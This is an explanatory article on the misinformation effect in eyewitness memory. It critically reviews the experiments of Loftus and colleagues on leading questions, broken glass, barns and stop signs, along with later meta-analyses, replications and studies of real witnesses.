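# Eyewitness Memory and Post-Event Information: From Loftus and Palmer to AI-Supplied Details

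## What is post-event information, and how is its effect measured?

Post-event information is anything a witness learns about an event after it happens, whether true or false. Someone who sees a car accident may later talk with other bystanders, answer a police officer's questions or read a news report, and any of these can supply a detail that the person never saw. If the detail is false, the person may later report it in good faith as part of the accident. The American psychologist Elizabeth Loftus did much of the early work on this in the 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) refers to many hundreds of experiments since then and dates the usual name for the result, the misinformation effect, to the late 1980s. It also notes that a true detail can make a witness's report more accurate.

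Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, tested about a thousand people on versions of the following case. A woman sees a red car stop at a stop sign, turn right and knock down a pedestrian. Afterwards she fills in a questionnaire, and one question is whether another car passed the red one while it stood at the yield sign. The question is about the other car, so she answers it and moves on. Later a researcher shows her two pictures, identical except that one has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, and asks which she saw, and she picks the one with the yield sign.

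Psychologists usually divide remembering into three stages. In encoding, a person takes in part of what is visible. In storage, the memory lasts or fades. In retrieval, the person brings it back to answer a question. The woman's mistake could come from any of these stages. She may have been watching the pedestrian and never noticed the sign, she may have noticed it and forgotten, or she may still have some memory of a stop sign that does not come to mind when she looks at the pictures. The questionnaire reached her during storage, but that alone does not show which stage it affected.

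In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described how English readers retold a Native American story about ghosts and changed the details that made little sense to them. He concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", which people build from a little outstanding detail and the general mass of their past experience. He therefore rejected the everyday view of memory as a record that can fade but cannot gain new content. If he was right, someone who rebuilds an accident from a few fragments can use details from a newspaper, including false ones, as readily as details they saw.

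Later writers have often turned this into the claim that memory is thoroughly unreliable. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002), concede that Bartlett sometimes wrote that way himself, but argue that neither his experiments nor his theory support the claim, and that he gave examples of impressively accurate recall. Wagoner, in *The Constructive Mind*, complains that "reconstructive" has come to mean "distorted", when Bartlett meant that people use the past to meet the needs of the present. Bartlett's theory helps explain why later information can get into a memory report, but how often it does, and how much difference it makes, has to be measured.

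### The three-phase experiment

The standard way to measure the effect of post-event information has three phases. First, participants witness an event, usually in slides or on film, so that the researcher knows exactly what was shown. Next, the misled group receives post-event information containing a false detail, and the control group does not. Finally, everyone takes a memory test on the original event. *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (Loftus, 2005) illustrates this with an experiment in which participants saw a man steal a girl's wallet and hurt her neck. Some then received a version in which he had hurt her arm. When asked about the original event, participants assigned such false details to it about 47% of the time.

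Researchers can deliver the false detail in several ways. The yield-sign item is a leading question, which takes the false detail for granted while asking about something else. Researchers can also use a written narrative, a mostly accurate account of the event that includes a few wrong details. In 1978 Loftus and colleagues presented one such account as the work of a person who had looked at the slides for far longer, which gave readers a reason to trust it over their own impression. The detail can also come from another witness or from media coverage. More recently it has come from AI systems. An AI-supplied detail is one that reaches a witness through a chatbot, an AI-written summary or report, or an AI-edited image.

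Post-event information also reaches witnesses by these routes outside the laboratory. In *On the Witness Stand*, Hugo Münsterberg (1908) described his own testimony against a man accused of burgling his house. Münsterberg, who directed the psychological laboratory at Harvard and was proud of his memory, swore that the burglars had come in through a cellar window. The police and everyone at the house had assumed so, but the burglars had broken the lock of the cellar door. He also swore that there were two burglars, only because the arrested man had insisted from the start that he had a companion and nobody had questioned it.

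### Control groups and chance

Münsterberg made other mistakes in the same testimony that he could not attribute to anyone else. He remembered a clock packed in wrapping paper when it was in a tablecloth, put candle drippings on the wrong floor, and left seven garments off the list of stolen clothes. Because people also misremember when no one has misled them, the rate of false reports among misled people means very little by itself.

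Measuring the effect of a false detail requires a control group that never received it, because some people would report that detail anyway, either by guessing or because it is common in such scenes. In an invented example, 100 people see a stop sign, read about a yield sign, and are then free to say what they saw. Forty report a yield sign. If 15 of 100 people in a control group also report one, the false detail accounts for 25 percentage points, but if 38 do, it accounts for only two. The 47% in the wallet example is hard to interpret because Loftus gives no matching figure for people who never received the false version.

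The misinformation effect is the difference in accuracy or in false reports between people who received a false detail and comparable people who did not. Definitions in the literature are sometimes looser. In the same review, Loftus first calls the effect an "impairment in memory" and later a change in reporting, which are different things. A person may report the yield sign because her memory has changed, or because she does not remember the sign and relies on the questionnaire. The experiment measures the difference between groups, which does not distinguish these two explanations.

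The number of people in each group also matters. With 100 in each group, a gap of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so readers can be confident that the false detail had an effect. With 20 in each group, the same percentages amount to 8 false reports against 3. The margin of error is then about 27 points, so the false detail may have had no effect.

The harm done by misleading information is best measured by comparing misled people with people who read nothing about the detail. Comparing them with people who read the correct detail, as Loftus and colleagues did in the first of their 1978 experiments before adding groups who read nothing about the sign, overstates the harm, because reading the correct detail improves accuracy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 55% of misled people choose the right sign, compared with 70% of people given no further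 information and 85% of people who read the correct sign. The misled group is 30 points below the correctly informed group, but 15 of those points are the benefit of the correct detail, and only the other 15 measure the harm.

Participants can also serve as their own controls if a researcher builds several critical details into one event and misleads each participant about only some of them. Because some details are harder to remember than others, the researcher can rotate them, so that each detail is a misled item for some participants and a control item for others.

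Many of these experiments end with a choice between two pictures, and here the percentages need a second reference point besides the control group. A person who remembers nothing about the sign will still choose correctly half the time. So 50% correct is chance performance, and it is evidence of no memory at all. If a proportion *k* of the group remembers the sign and everyone else guesses, the expected share of correct answers is

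*k* + (1 − *k*)/2.

A group that scores 70% therefore contains, on this simple model, 40% who remember and 60% who guess, half of them luckily.

Forgetting can lower a score to 50% but no further. If a group scores well below that, say 35%, something must have drawn some of its members towards the wrong picture. If a control group scores 50%, its members have no detectable memory of the sign for a false detail to damage, so any gap between them and the misled group comes from the suggestion swaying people who would otherwise have guessed.

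This reasoning assumes that guessers have no preference between the two signs. Suppose that 70% of them choose the stop sign, perhaps because it is more familiar. If every participant had seen a yield sign, a group with no memory of it would score 30%, which could be mistaken for an effect of misleading information. Loftus and colleagues dealt with this by showing half their participants a stop sign and half a yield sign. Guessers then score 70% in one half and 30% in the other, which averages to 50%.

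In the standard test, participants choose between the original detail and the suggested one. Some researchers use a modified test, which replaces the suggested detail with a new one, to find out whether the suggestion has harmed the memory itself.

### Two intervals

Time enters the experiment twice. The event-to-suggestion interval is the time between witnessing the event and meeting the false detail. The suggestion-to-test interval is the time between meeting the false detail and taking the test. Together they make up the retention interval, the whole time from event to test. For a witness who sees an accident on a Monday, reads a faulty news report on Thursday and gives a statement the following Monday, the timeline is this:

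```
Monday               Thursday                  Monday
event -------------- false detail ------------ test
      event-to-suggestion       suggestion-to-test
      interval: 3 days          interval: 4 days
|------------ retention interval: 7 days ----------|
```

The retention interval would be seven days whether she read the report on the first Monday, an hour after the accident, or on the second, in the police station's waiting room, but the event-to-suggestion and suggestion-to-test intervals would differ. According to Loftus, a long event-to-suggestion interval gives the original memory time to weaken, so the witness is less likely to notice that the report contradicts it. The suggestion-to-test interval affects whether she still remembers reading the report when she makes her statement. An experimenter who varies only the retention interval cannot separate these two effects.

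The 1978 experiments had a version of this problem. Loftus and colleagues gave the questionnaire either straight after the slides or just before the test, so either the interval before the questionnaire or the one after it was always close to zero. They acknowledged in a footnote that it would have been better to vary both intervals, but that would have taken nearly three times as many participants. They doubted that the fuller design would have changed any conclusion. They may be right, but in real cases both intervals are often long.

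### Before 1974

Psychologists began studying testimony some seventy years before 1974, when Loftus and John Palmer found that the wording of a question could shift people's estimates of a car's speed. Histories of the misinformation effect usually begin with that finding. Sporer (1982), in *A brief history of the psychology of testimony*, traces the field to Alfred Binet in France and William Stern in Germany. Loh (1981), in *Psycholegal Research*, describes how Stern showed people pictures, questioned them in more and less suggestive ways, and found that errors were the norm. Others staged incidents, such as a quarrel between two students in a Berlin seminar, recounted by Münsterberg, in which one drew a revolver and it went off. The professor then had the class write down what had happened. The best account was wrong or incomplete on 26% of the points, the worst on 80%. Münsterberg also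 reports that when about forty people looked at a picture of a farmer's room and then answered leading questions about a stove and other things that were not in it, only 59% of the answers were correct. He gives no figure for the same questions in neutral wording, so we can't tell how much of the error the suggestion caused.

In the United States this work soon lapsed. Münsterberg had called lawyers "obdurate" for ignoring psychology, and in 1909 the evidence scholar John Wigmore replied with a satire in which the legal profession sues Münsterberg for libel and wins. By Loh's account, American psychologists then largely left the law alone. Some disowned Münsterberg's exaggerations, and others looked down on all applied work. For about fifteen years little appeared beyond reviews of European research, most of them by the psychologist G. M. Whipple, who wrote one almost every year from 1910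 to 1917. Court procedure also played a part, because a German judge questioned the witnesses and could call in a psychologist to help assess them, whereas in an American trial the opposing parties do the questioning. Lawyers led the revival of interest around 1930, and by mid-century experimental psychologists had mostly stopped studying memory.

Wigmore's satire contained two serious objections. One was that witnesses' errors matter only if they lead to wrong verdicts. He later staged incidents of his own, had witnesses testify about them to a jury, and found that the jury got closer to the truth than the witnesses' errors suggested it would. The other was that the experiments yield averages for groups, while a court has to judge one particular witness. Loh thought this objection still applied to the research of 1981. A control group does not solve the problem. In the invented example above,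 40 misled people report a yield sign and about 15 of them would have done so anyway, but the data don't identify the other 25 or so, who reported it because they were misled.

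## What did the first experiments find?

In the early 1970s, Loftus moved from research on memory for words and concepts to eyewitness memory because she wanted her work to have a more obvious practical use. She ran her 1974 study with John Palmer, then an undergraduate. In *Research as it Happens*, a podcast about repeating the study, the psychologist Rolf Zwaan traces it partly to a lunch Loftus had with a cousin who was a lawyer.

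### Smashed and hit

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, asked about the speed of cars, which people judge badly. In an earlier test they mention, Air Force personnel who knew beforehand that they would have to estimate a car's speed gave answers from 10 to 50 mph, when the car was going 12. Loftus and Palmer thought that when people are this unsure, the wording of a question might be enough to shift their answers.

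Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents, cut from driver's education films. After each film, the students wrote an account of the accident and then answered some questions. For nine students, one of these was "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Each of the other four groups of nine got the same question with a different verb. The average estimates were 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

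The choice of verb changed the average estimate by up to 9 mph, while the cars' actual speed hardly affected it. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds. The students' estimates averaged 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash and 36.1 mph for one of the two 40 mph crashes. No group was asked a neutral question, so we can't tell whether "smashed" raised the estimates or "contacted" lowered them.

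Loftus and Palmer considered two explanations. The first was response bias, in which a student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph says 40 because she heard the word "smashed", but her memory of the film doesn't change. The second was that the word changes her memory, so she remembers a worse accident than the one she saw. If so, they reasoned, she might also "remember" other details that fit a fast crash but weren't in the film.

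Their second experiment looked for such a thing. They showed 150 students a film, less than a minute long, of an accident involving several cars. Fifty students then answered a version of the speed question that used "smashed into", fifty answered one that used "hit", and fifty, the control group, got no question about speed. A week later the students came back and, without seeing the film again, answered ten more questions. The film had shown no broken glass, but one of the questions was "Did you see any broken glass?"

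| Verb in the speed question | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed | 16 | 34 |
| Hit | 7 | 43 |
| No speed question | 6 | 44 |

In the "smashed" group, 32% reported seeing broken glass, compared with 12% of the control group. With 50 people in each group, that 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The "hit" group did not differ detectably from the control group. Two thirds of the people who read "smashed" still correctly answered a week later that they had seen no glass.

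Simple response bias could explain the speed estimates, but it does not predict the reports of broken glass. If "smashed" only led a hesitating student to choose a higher number, it would have given her no reason to report glass a week later.

A student who was asked about cars that "smashed" and later reported broken glass did not necessarily remember the film differently. She might have remembered giving a high speed and inferred that there must have been glass. Loftus and Palmer checked this by comparing students who had given similar speeds. Among those who had said 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the smashed group and 9% of the hit group reported glass. Averaged over four bands of speed, the gap between the two verbs was 12 points, compared with 18 before they took speed into account. They concluded that the verb must do more than raise the estimate. But the comparison spreads 50 students per verb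 over four bands, which leaves few in each, and a speed estimate is a crude measure of how bad a student thought the accident was. She might also have remembered the word "smashed" and inferred glass from that, whatever speed she had given.

Loftus and Palmer proposed that what a person sees and what she learns afterwards merge over time, until she can't tell which one a detail came from. "All we have is one 'memory,'" they wrote. The results fit this proposal, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody asked the students where they thought their memory of the glass came from.

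There is also some doubt about what was in the film. Zwaan, in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, reports a recent conversation in which Loftus recalled that the participants may have heard glass breaking, although they saw none. All three groups watched the same film, so the sound cannot by itself explain why the smashed group reported glass more often. It would, however, make "yes" a more reasonable answer than textbooks suggest, and it might account for some of the six people in the control group who gave it. The original materials no longer exist, so nobody can check, and several later attempts to reproduce the effect of the verb on speed estimates have failed, including two experiments with 1,204 people by Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*

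### A barn that was not there

Loftus herself soon pointed out that "smashed" was hardly false information, since the cars had collided. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four further experiments, with 490 students in all, that used questions that take some fact for granted. Loftus calls such a fact a presupposition.

Loftus first tested the effect of mentioning a true detail. Students watched a film in which a car runs a stop sign and causes a five-car collision. Half of them then answered the question "How fast was Car A going when it ran the stop sign?", and the other half were asked about its speed when it turned right. A few minutes later, at the end of the same questionnaire, all of them said whether they had seen a stop sign. Of those whose question had mentioned the sign, 53% said yes, compared with 35% of the others, so accurate post-event information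 had made their reports more accurate.

Loftus saw two ways this could happen. The question might strengthen a memory of the sign that the student already had. Or the student might picture the scene to answer the question, add a stop sign because it mentioned one, and later report the sign she had pictured. She could do that whether or not she had noticed a sign in the film, so a question should also be able to introduce things that were never there.

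In the next experiment, 40 students saw eight demonstrators disrupt a class. The questionnaire asked half of them about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and half about the leader of "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, those who had read "four" remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators and those who had read "twelve" remembered 8.85. Only two people in each group gave the exact number from the questionnaire. When Loftus left them out, the averages were still 6.67 and 8.50, so most of the gap did not come from people repeating the number they had read. Everyone had read a false number, so the experiment does not show how much each number changed people's answers.

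In the barn experiment, Loftus showed 150 students a short videotape of a car accident and then asked how fast a white sports car had been going on a country road. For half of the students, the question also mentioned the car passing a barn, although the video showed no barn. A week later, 13 of these 75 students (17.3%) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 of the 75 (2.7%) whose question had not mentioned one. Because the students had no real memory of a barn for the question to strengthen, Loftus concluded that some of them had added one to what they remembered.

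An obvious objection is that the students may have remembered only the word. Someone who is asked about a barn a week later may think that she recalls something about a barn, and conclude that she must have seen it. In that case it should make no difference whether the earlier question took the barn for granted or merely asked whether there was one. Loftus tested this on 150 students with a film, shot from inside a car, that ends with the car hitting a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another answered questions that presupposed the same five things, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A control group answered neither kind. To keep the students from noticing the false presuppositions, Loftus hid the five questions among 40 others. A week later all three groups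 answered the direct questions. These are the percentages who said yes:

| Item (not in the film) | Control group | Earlier direct question | Earlier false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| Truck at the start | 0 | 8 | 22 |
| Center line on the road | 8 | 14 | 26 |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26 | 36 | 54 |
| Barn | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| Average | 8.4 | 15.6 | 29.2 |

Merely asking about an object raised later false reports of it by about 7 percentage points on average, a difference too small for Loftus to rule out chance. Questions that presupposed the object raised them by about 21 points. So mentioning the object may account for part of the effect, but probably not for most of it. Loftus's test of the difference between asking and presupposing treats the five questions as independent, although the same people answered all of them, and this makes the result look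 more certain than it is. Still, presupposing the object led to more false reports than asking about it on all five questions.

A man was pushing the carriage, but a quarter of the people who had not been misled said they had seen a woman, probably because they expected one. So the false presupposition accounts for only 28 of the 54 percentage points in the last column, compared with 20 of the 26 for the school bus.

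### Stop sign or yield sign

The barn did not contradict anything the students had seen, so they could accept it without giving up anything they remembered. It is harder to see why people would accept a detail that conflicts with what they saw, and Loftus and colleagues tested such a detail in 1978 with the red car and its two possible signs. They also tested people's memory with pictures, because the earlier tests had all been in words, and a question in words might remind people of the questionnaire's wording instead of the scene.

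In a pilot experiment, 129 people saw 30 slides of the accident and answered 20 questions, the seventeenth of which mentioned either the right sign or the wrong one. They then looked at slides one at a time and said whether they had seen each before. Misled participants said yes to the slide they had seen 71% of the time and to the slide with the other sign 70% of the time, so as a group they could not tell the two apart. Much of this apparently complete loss of memory for the sign came from the test method. Most participants said yes to whichever of the two slides appeared first, even when the original slides and the questionnaire had both included the other sign, because they were recognizing the intersection and the sign made little difference to them.

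For this reason the later experiments showed people the two slides side by side and made them choose. In Experiment 1, 195 students did an unrelated 20-minute reading task between the questionnaire and the test. Of those who had read the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those who had read the wrong one. This is the most dramatic comparison in the paper, but without a control group the 34-point gap overstates the harm. Loftus and colleagues stress that 41% is below the 50% expected from guessing. The evidence for that is thin, because their test counted only deviations in the expected direction. With 100 people, the margin of error around 41% is about 10 points, which is just enough to include 50%.

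Experiment 2 added a control group, for whom the question mentioned only "the intersection". Of the 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after reading about the right sign, 19 after reading about no sign, and 13 after reading about the wrong one. Compared with the control group, accuracy was 7 percentage points higher with the right sign and 20 points lower with the wrong one, although with groups this small neither figure is reliable by itself. Experiment 3, which had 648 participants and varied the timing of the questionnaire, confirmed that accurate information improved performance and misleading information lowered it.

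Experiment 2 mainly addressed demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to give the answer they think the researcher wants. The misled participants might have remembered both the stop sign and the questionnaire's mention of a yield sign, and gone along with the questionnaire to be helpful. So after the test, Loftus and colleagues explained the study's purpose and asked everyone which sign they had seen and which sign, if any, the questionnaire had mentioned. Participants who had only been going along with the questionnaire could now answer both questions correctly. Of the 17 people who had read the wrong sign and then chosen wrongly, only two (12%) did so.

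Random guessing would get both answers right one time in six, so two out of 17 is about what chance would produce. It is unlikely that many of these participants were hiding an accurate memory. But the result does not rule out every form of compliance. A participant who remembered the stop sign but had forgotten what the questionnaire mentioned would count as wrong. A participant might also have been unwilling to contradict the choice she had just made. And the debriefing would not identify someone who had no memory of the sign and had chosen "yield" because the questionnaire was her only information. Loftus and colleagues write in their general discussion that most of these people "persisted in claiming that they had seen the incorrect item", but this goes beyond their published figures, which show only how many got both answers right.

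### Did they notice the sign at all?

If people never took in the sign, then the questionnaire did not change their memory and only supplied a missing detail, much as it did with the barn. Experiment 4 tested whether people had taken in the sign. Ninety people saw the slides and, without being misled, filled in a sketch of the intersection with as many details as they could remember. On half of the sketches, the red car was already drawn near the corner where the sign stood, and on the other half it was missing.

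When the sketch had no car on it, about a third of the participants drew or named the correct sign. When it included the car, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign did so. Loftus and colleagues conclude that at least half of the participants had encoded the sign. Because the slides were the same and only the reminder differed, the results also show that people can remember a detail and leave it out. In a trial run with no car on the sketch, people had concentrated on the crosswalk, where the pedestrian was hit.

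So roughly half of the participants had a memory of the sign that a false detail could affect, at least within ten minutes of the slides. We can't tell from the drawings whether the others remembered the sign but didn't think to draw it, or never noticed it. The misled group in the other experiments must have been a similar mixture, and its overall score does not show which members the questionnaire swayed. Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the false sign had altered the original memory or whether both signs remained in memory and competed. Psychologists went on to dispute this for years.

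### Other objects

The sign results all come from a single pair of slides, and that pair may have been unusual. Experiment 5 used a new series, in which a man eating an apple walks into a parking lot and a car backs into him. Four slides had two versions, such as one with a pair of skis leaning against a tree and one with a shovel there instead. The 80 participants then read a description of the scene that got some of these objects wrong. They chose the correct slide 55.3% of the time when the description had been wrong about the object and 70.8% when it had not mentioned the object.

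Misleading information lowered accuracy by 15.5 points here. This is a better estimate of the harm than the 34 points from Experiment 1, though it rests on only four objects. Misled participants also did better than with the signs, where about 42% were correct after a similar delay. Loftus and colleagues suggest that this is because shovels vary. Someone who reads about a shovel imagines one, and if the shovel on the test slide looks different, she can reject that slide without remembering the skis. Stop signs all look alike, so an imagined one will match. If they are right, the size of the effect depends partly on how closely the test picture resembles what people imagined, which is unrelated to how well they remember the original. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, used a car accident made in a video game and again found that misled people reported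 the correct sign less often than controls.

### How far the results reach

All the participants the three papers identify were students, most of them at the University of Washington. They watched films or slides for a few minutes, usually in groups, and nothing depended on their answers. Loftus and colleagues write that their scenes were highly naturalistic and had "a high degree of ecological validity", meaning that they resembled ordinary life. That is a fair claim relative to the older experiments they cite, in which people saw simple shapes with verbal labels and later drew them. It is less convincing relative to a real accident, where a witness may be frightened, may know the people involved, and may have to defend her account to the police.

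The details in these experiments were also minor. Loftus and colleagues call the sign peripheral, and the barn, the broken glass and the skis were no more important to what happened. The researchers did not try to convince the students that the car had missed the pedestrian. The results are therefore evidence about things that people barely attended to, and they may not apply to the main events of an accident. But such details can matter a great deal in court, for example when a driver's trial depends on whether he had to stop at the corner or only give way.

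## How large is the effect, and does it hold for real witnesses?

The experiments of the 1970s tested students, mostly at one university, in groups as small as nine. Researchers have since run hundreds more. A 2026 meta-analysis, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, pools the results of 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants. Many of the studies made more than one comparison, so there are 1,998 estimates of the effect. The average is *g* = 0.735, which the researchers call substantial.

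Researchers calculate *g* by dividing the difference in average accuracy between the control group and the misled group by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. This puts a test about one road sign and a test about twenty details on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.735 means that about 77% of the control group score above the average misled participant, not that 73.5% of people accept a false detail.

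*g* also doesn't translate into a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose that 70% of a control group and 55% of a misled group get any given detail right. If the test covers a single detail, everyone scores either 0 or 100%, so individual scores spread widely and *g* is about 0.31. If it covers six details, people's scores bunch closer to the average, and the same 15-point gap gives a *g* of about 0.77. So the 0.735 is useful for comparing one set of experiments with another, but a court can't use it to estimate how often a misled witness will be wrong.

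The effect also varies widely between experiments. The 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.663 to 0.808, but it describes only the uncertainty about the average. An estimated 92% or so of the variation between results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. This statistic, called I², does not measure how big those differences are, but the researchers also estimate the variance of the underlying effects at 0.697, which makes their standard deviation about 0.83. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between roughly −0.9 and 2.4, and about one in five is zero or negative, meaning that misled people did no worse than controls. This is less surprising given that the researchers included experiments designed to weaken the effect, for example by warning people afterwards about the false information.

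The first version of the meta-analysis put the average effect at 0.739, a revision lowered it to 0.659 with almost the same studies, and the latest version is back near the first estimate. The earlier confidence intervals were more than six times as wide as the latest one (the first ran from 0.258 to 1.220). The latest version has only about 13% more estimates, far too few to explain the change, so most of the new precision must come from a different analysis. An average around 0.7 seems safe, but the latest interval may be too narrow.

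Because the results vary so much, the researchers suggest thinking of the misinformation effect as "a constellation of related phenomena". They believe it combines changes in memory with test-taking strategies. The early experiments suggested several such processes, including inferring broken glass from "smashed" and trusting the questionnaire about an unnoticed sign. Variation alone doesn't prove that several processes are at work, since the effect of a single process can also vary with conditions, as a drug's effect varies with dose. Whether there is one process or several, the average effect is a poor guide to any particular case.

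### Why better memory goes with a larger effect

The meta-analysis also found that the effect is larger in experiments where the control group is more accurate. This is surprising, because someone who clearly remembers a stop sign should be harder to mislead. Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, had found the same link in 44 comparisons from earlier studies, all of which used the modified test, which leaves out the suggested detail. The correlation between control accuracy and the size of the effect was .54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

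One explanation is that a false detail can only damage a memory that exists. On the same simple guessing model as before, a control group in which a proportion *k* remember the sign scores 1/2 + *k*/2. If the false detail wipes out the memory of a proportion *d* of those who remembered, and they now guess too, the misled group scores 1/2 + *k*(1 − *d*)/2. The gap between the groups is

*kd*/2.

Suppose *d* is 30%. If only 20% of people remembered the sign, the control group scores 60% and the gap is 3 percentage points. If 80% remembered it, the control group scores 90% and the gap is 12 points, although the false detail makes the same share of those who remembered the sign lose the memory. The division by two is there because people who have lost the memory still guess correctly half the time.

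The link cannot hold when memory is nearly perfect, because people who are sure of what they saw will reject the false detail. Payne and colleagues therefore excluded four comparisons in which both groups scored about 94% or more.

Payne and colleagues also rejected luck as an explanation for their correlation. The size of the effect is control accuracy minus misled accuracy, so the control score is part of both measures they correlated. A control group that does well by luck will make the effect look large. Their computer simulations confirmed that luck alone can produce a positive correlation. But they reasoned that luck should produce large reversed effects, with the misled group ahead, about as often as large normal ones, and very few of the 44 comparisons showed a large reversal.

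This argument shows that the average effect is not zero, but not that the correlation is real. A constant effect of about 4 points, the average they found, would also produce few large reversals once chance variation was added. If scores differed between studies only by chance, the expected correlation would be about .71, higher than the one observed. The 2026 meta-analysis has the same built-in overlap, because control accuracy is part of every effect it includes. There are good theoretical reasons to expect the link, but its strength is uncertain.

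A witness who saw very little can still add false details, such as the yield sign, to her statement. In an experiment on people who barely noticed the sign, accuracy may hardly fall because it was already low.

### Repeating the experiments

The verb experiment is the most famous study of eyewitness memory, and attempts to repeat it have mostly failed. According to Holmes and colleagues, J. Don Read and colleagues found in 1978 that people gave similar speeds whether the question said "smashed", "hit" or "bumped", and another team failed to find the effect ten years later. Raghunath, Fultz and Sanchez compared "smashed into" with "made contact" and found no difference in speed estimates, whether people watched videos or looked at still images (*Car Crash Speed Estimates Not Biased by Leading Questions*, 2021). Some researchers found the effect only in certain cases, such as accidents in unfamiliar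 places, or among 12- to 14-year-olds but not among younger children or college students. No theory explains these exceptions, so they may be flukes.

Holmes and colleagues noticed that none of the published replications had asked people to write an account of the accident before estimating the speed, as Loftus and Palmer's students did. Describing a scene can distort the visual memory of it, which might make people rely more on the verb. They showed about 800 people a nine-second video of a crash and had half of them describe it, while the others listed countries and their capitals. The verb made no detectable difference in either condition. They then tested 403 people with a stronger contrast, "smashed into" against "contacted". When asked what speeds these words imply in general, this group gave averages of about 59 mph for "smashed" and 18 mph for "contacted". Yet the verb had no detectable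 effect on their estimates for the crash they had just watched.

The verb may still influence some people. Participants who wrote shorter descriptions were more likely to give a higher speed after "smashed". Holmes and colleagues suggest that people who remember less of the event rely more on the wording. They found this pattern in both experiments, but by exploring the data rather than by predicting it. They also point out that their participants watched a single clip online, and had probably seen many more crashes on screen than students had in 1974. But the original estimates came from only nine students per verb, and luck quite possibly exaggerated the differences.

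These failures concern the speed estimates. Holmes and colleagues did not ask participants about broken glass a week later, so they did not test that finding. Zwaan is preparing a large replication in about 20 languages. This is difficult because the words for "hit" and "smashed" have to convey the same force in each language, and 80 km/h may not feel as fast to one driver as 50 mph does to another.

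Experiments with false details have replicated much better. Wiechert and colleagues reproduced the road-sign result, and Ito, Barzykowski and colleagues (2019), in *Eyewitness memory distortion following co-witness discussion*, repeated a 2008 experiment in which the false detail comes from another witness. They tested 486 people in Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Poland, Portugal, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Two participants sat side by side and watched what they believed was the same film, but each saw a slightly different version. They then answered questions together, which led them to discuss the details that differed, and afterward each took a recognition test alone. In all ten countries, people often gave an answer that they had only heard from their partner. If there were no effect, all ten samples would differ in the predicted direction only about one time in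 a thousand.

People were especially likely to make this mistake if they had not disputed their partner's answer during the discussion. Arguing may protect the memory, but Ito and colleagues did not assign anyone to argue, and the people who objected may have remembered the film better.

### Witnesses outside the laboratory

Nobody in these experiments had seen a crime. The best-known study of real witnesses is by John Yuille and Judith Cutshall, who in 1986 published interviews with people who had seen a shooting at a gun shop in Vancouver. According to InThinking's teaching guide *Yuille & Cutshall (1986)*, they wanted to know whether leading questions would affect people who had seen a real and upsetting event. Student notes on Knowt say they interviewed 13 witnesses four months after the shooting, compared their answers with their original police statements, and put their accuracy at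 79 to 84%. The notes add that questions about a broken headlight and a yellow panel on a car, neither of which existed, did not mislead the witnesses. A summary by Pamoja Education says, a little more cautiously, that leading questions did not overly influence them. It adds that their accounts changed little over time, but that they were poor at remembering colors and at estimating people's age, height and weight.

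These results are good evidence that witnesses can give accurate accounts of a violent crime months later, but weaker evidence that real witnesses resist false information. In Loftus's barn experiment, 17% of the students whose question mentioned the barn later reported seeing it. If each of 13 witnesses had the same chance of accepting a false detail, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. At the 29% average from the baby-carriage experiment, that chance would be only about 1%, so the Vancouver witnesses probably did better than the students in that experiment. But Yuille and Cutshall asked about the headlight and the panel directly, which makes it easier for a witness to say no than a false presupposition does.

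A study led by Charles Morgan, published in 2013 and described in a 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, comes closer to the laboratory method but tested people under stress. Military personnel went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation as part of a training exercise, and some of them later received misinformation about the room or their interrogator. Some came to believe that the room had contained a weapon or a telephone, and others identified the wrong person as their interrogator. The early experiments had changed only minor details, but the interrogator's face was a central part of this experience, so the misinformation effect is not limited to things people barely noticed.

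Loftus and colleagues also take the study as evidence that stress makes memory less accurate, but it can't show this by itself, because everyone they describe went through the interrogation. A separate meta-analysis of 27 studies found that high stress during an event reduces accuracy. Loftus and colleagues present their results as a correction to the popular idea that a terrifying experience leaves an imprint on the mind, but that idea may no longer be popular. In a survey published as *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory*, 94% of 109 laypeople agreed that very high stress impairs the accuracy of testimony, as did 95% of 37 eyewitness researchers and 81% of 36 researchers who study basic memory processes. Some people who give expert opinions on trauma still claim that its central details neither fade nor change, but *Myths of trauma memory* cites several studies in which people forgot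 such details.

False information can also lead people to report whole incidents that never happened. Lommen, Engelhard and van den Hout (2013), in *Susceptibility to long-term misinformation effect outside of the laboratory*, studied 249 soldiers who had served in Afghanistan. Two months after the soldiers came home, an interviewer asked about stressful events on their tour and subtly introduced one that had never happened. Seven months later, 26% reported on a questionnaire that they had experienced it, although they had denied it in the interview. The study had no control group, so the 26% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of the suggestion. Soldiers who scored lower on cognitive tests were more likely to report the event, as were those with both high arousal and many stressful experiences.

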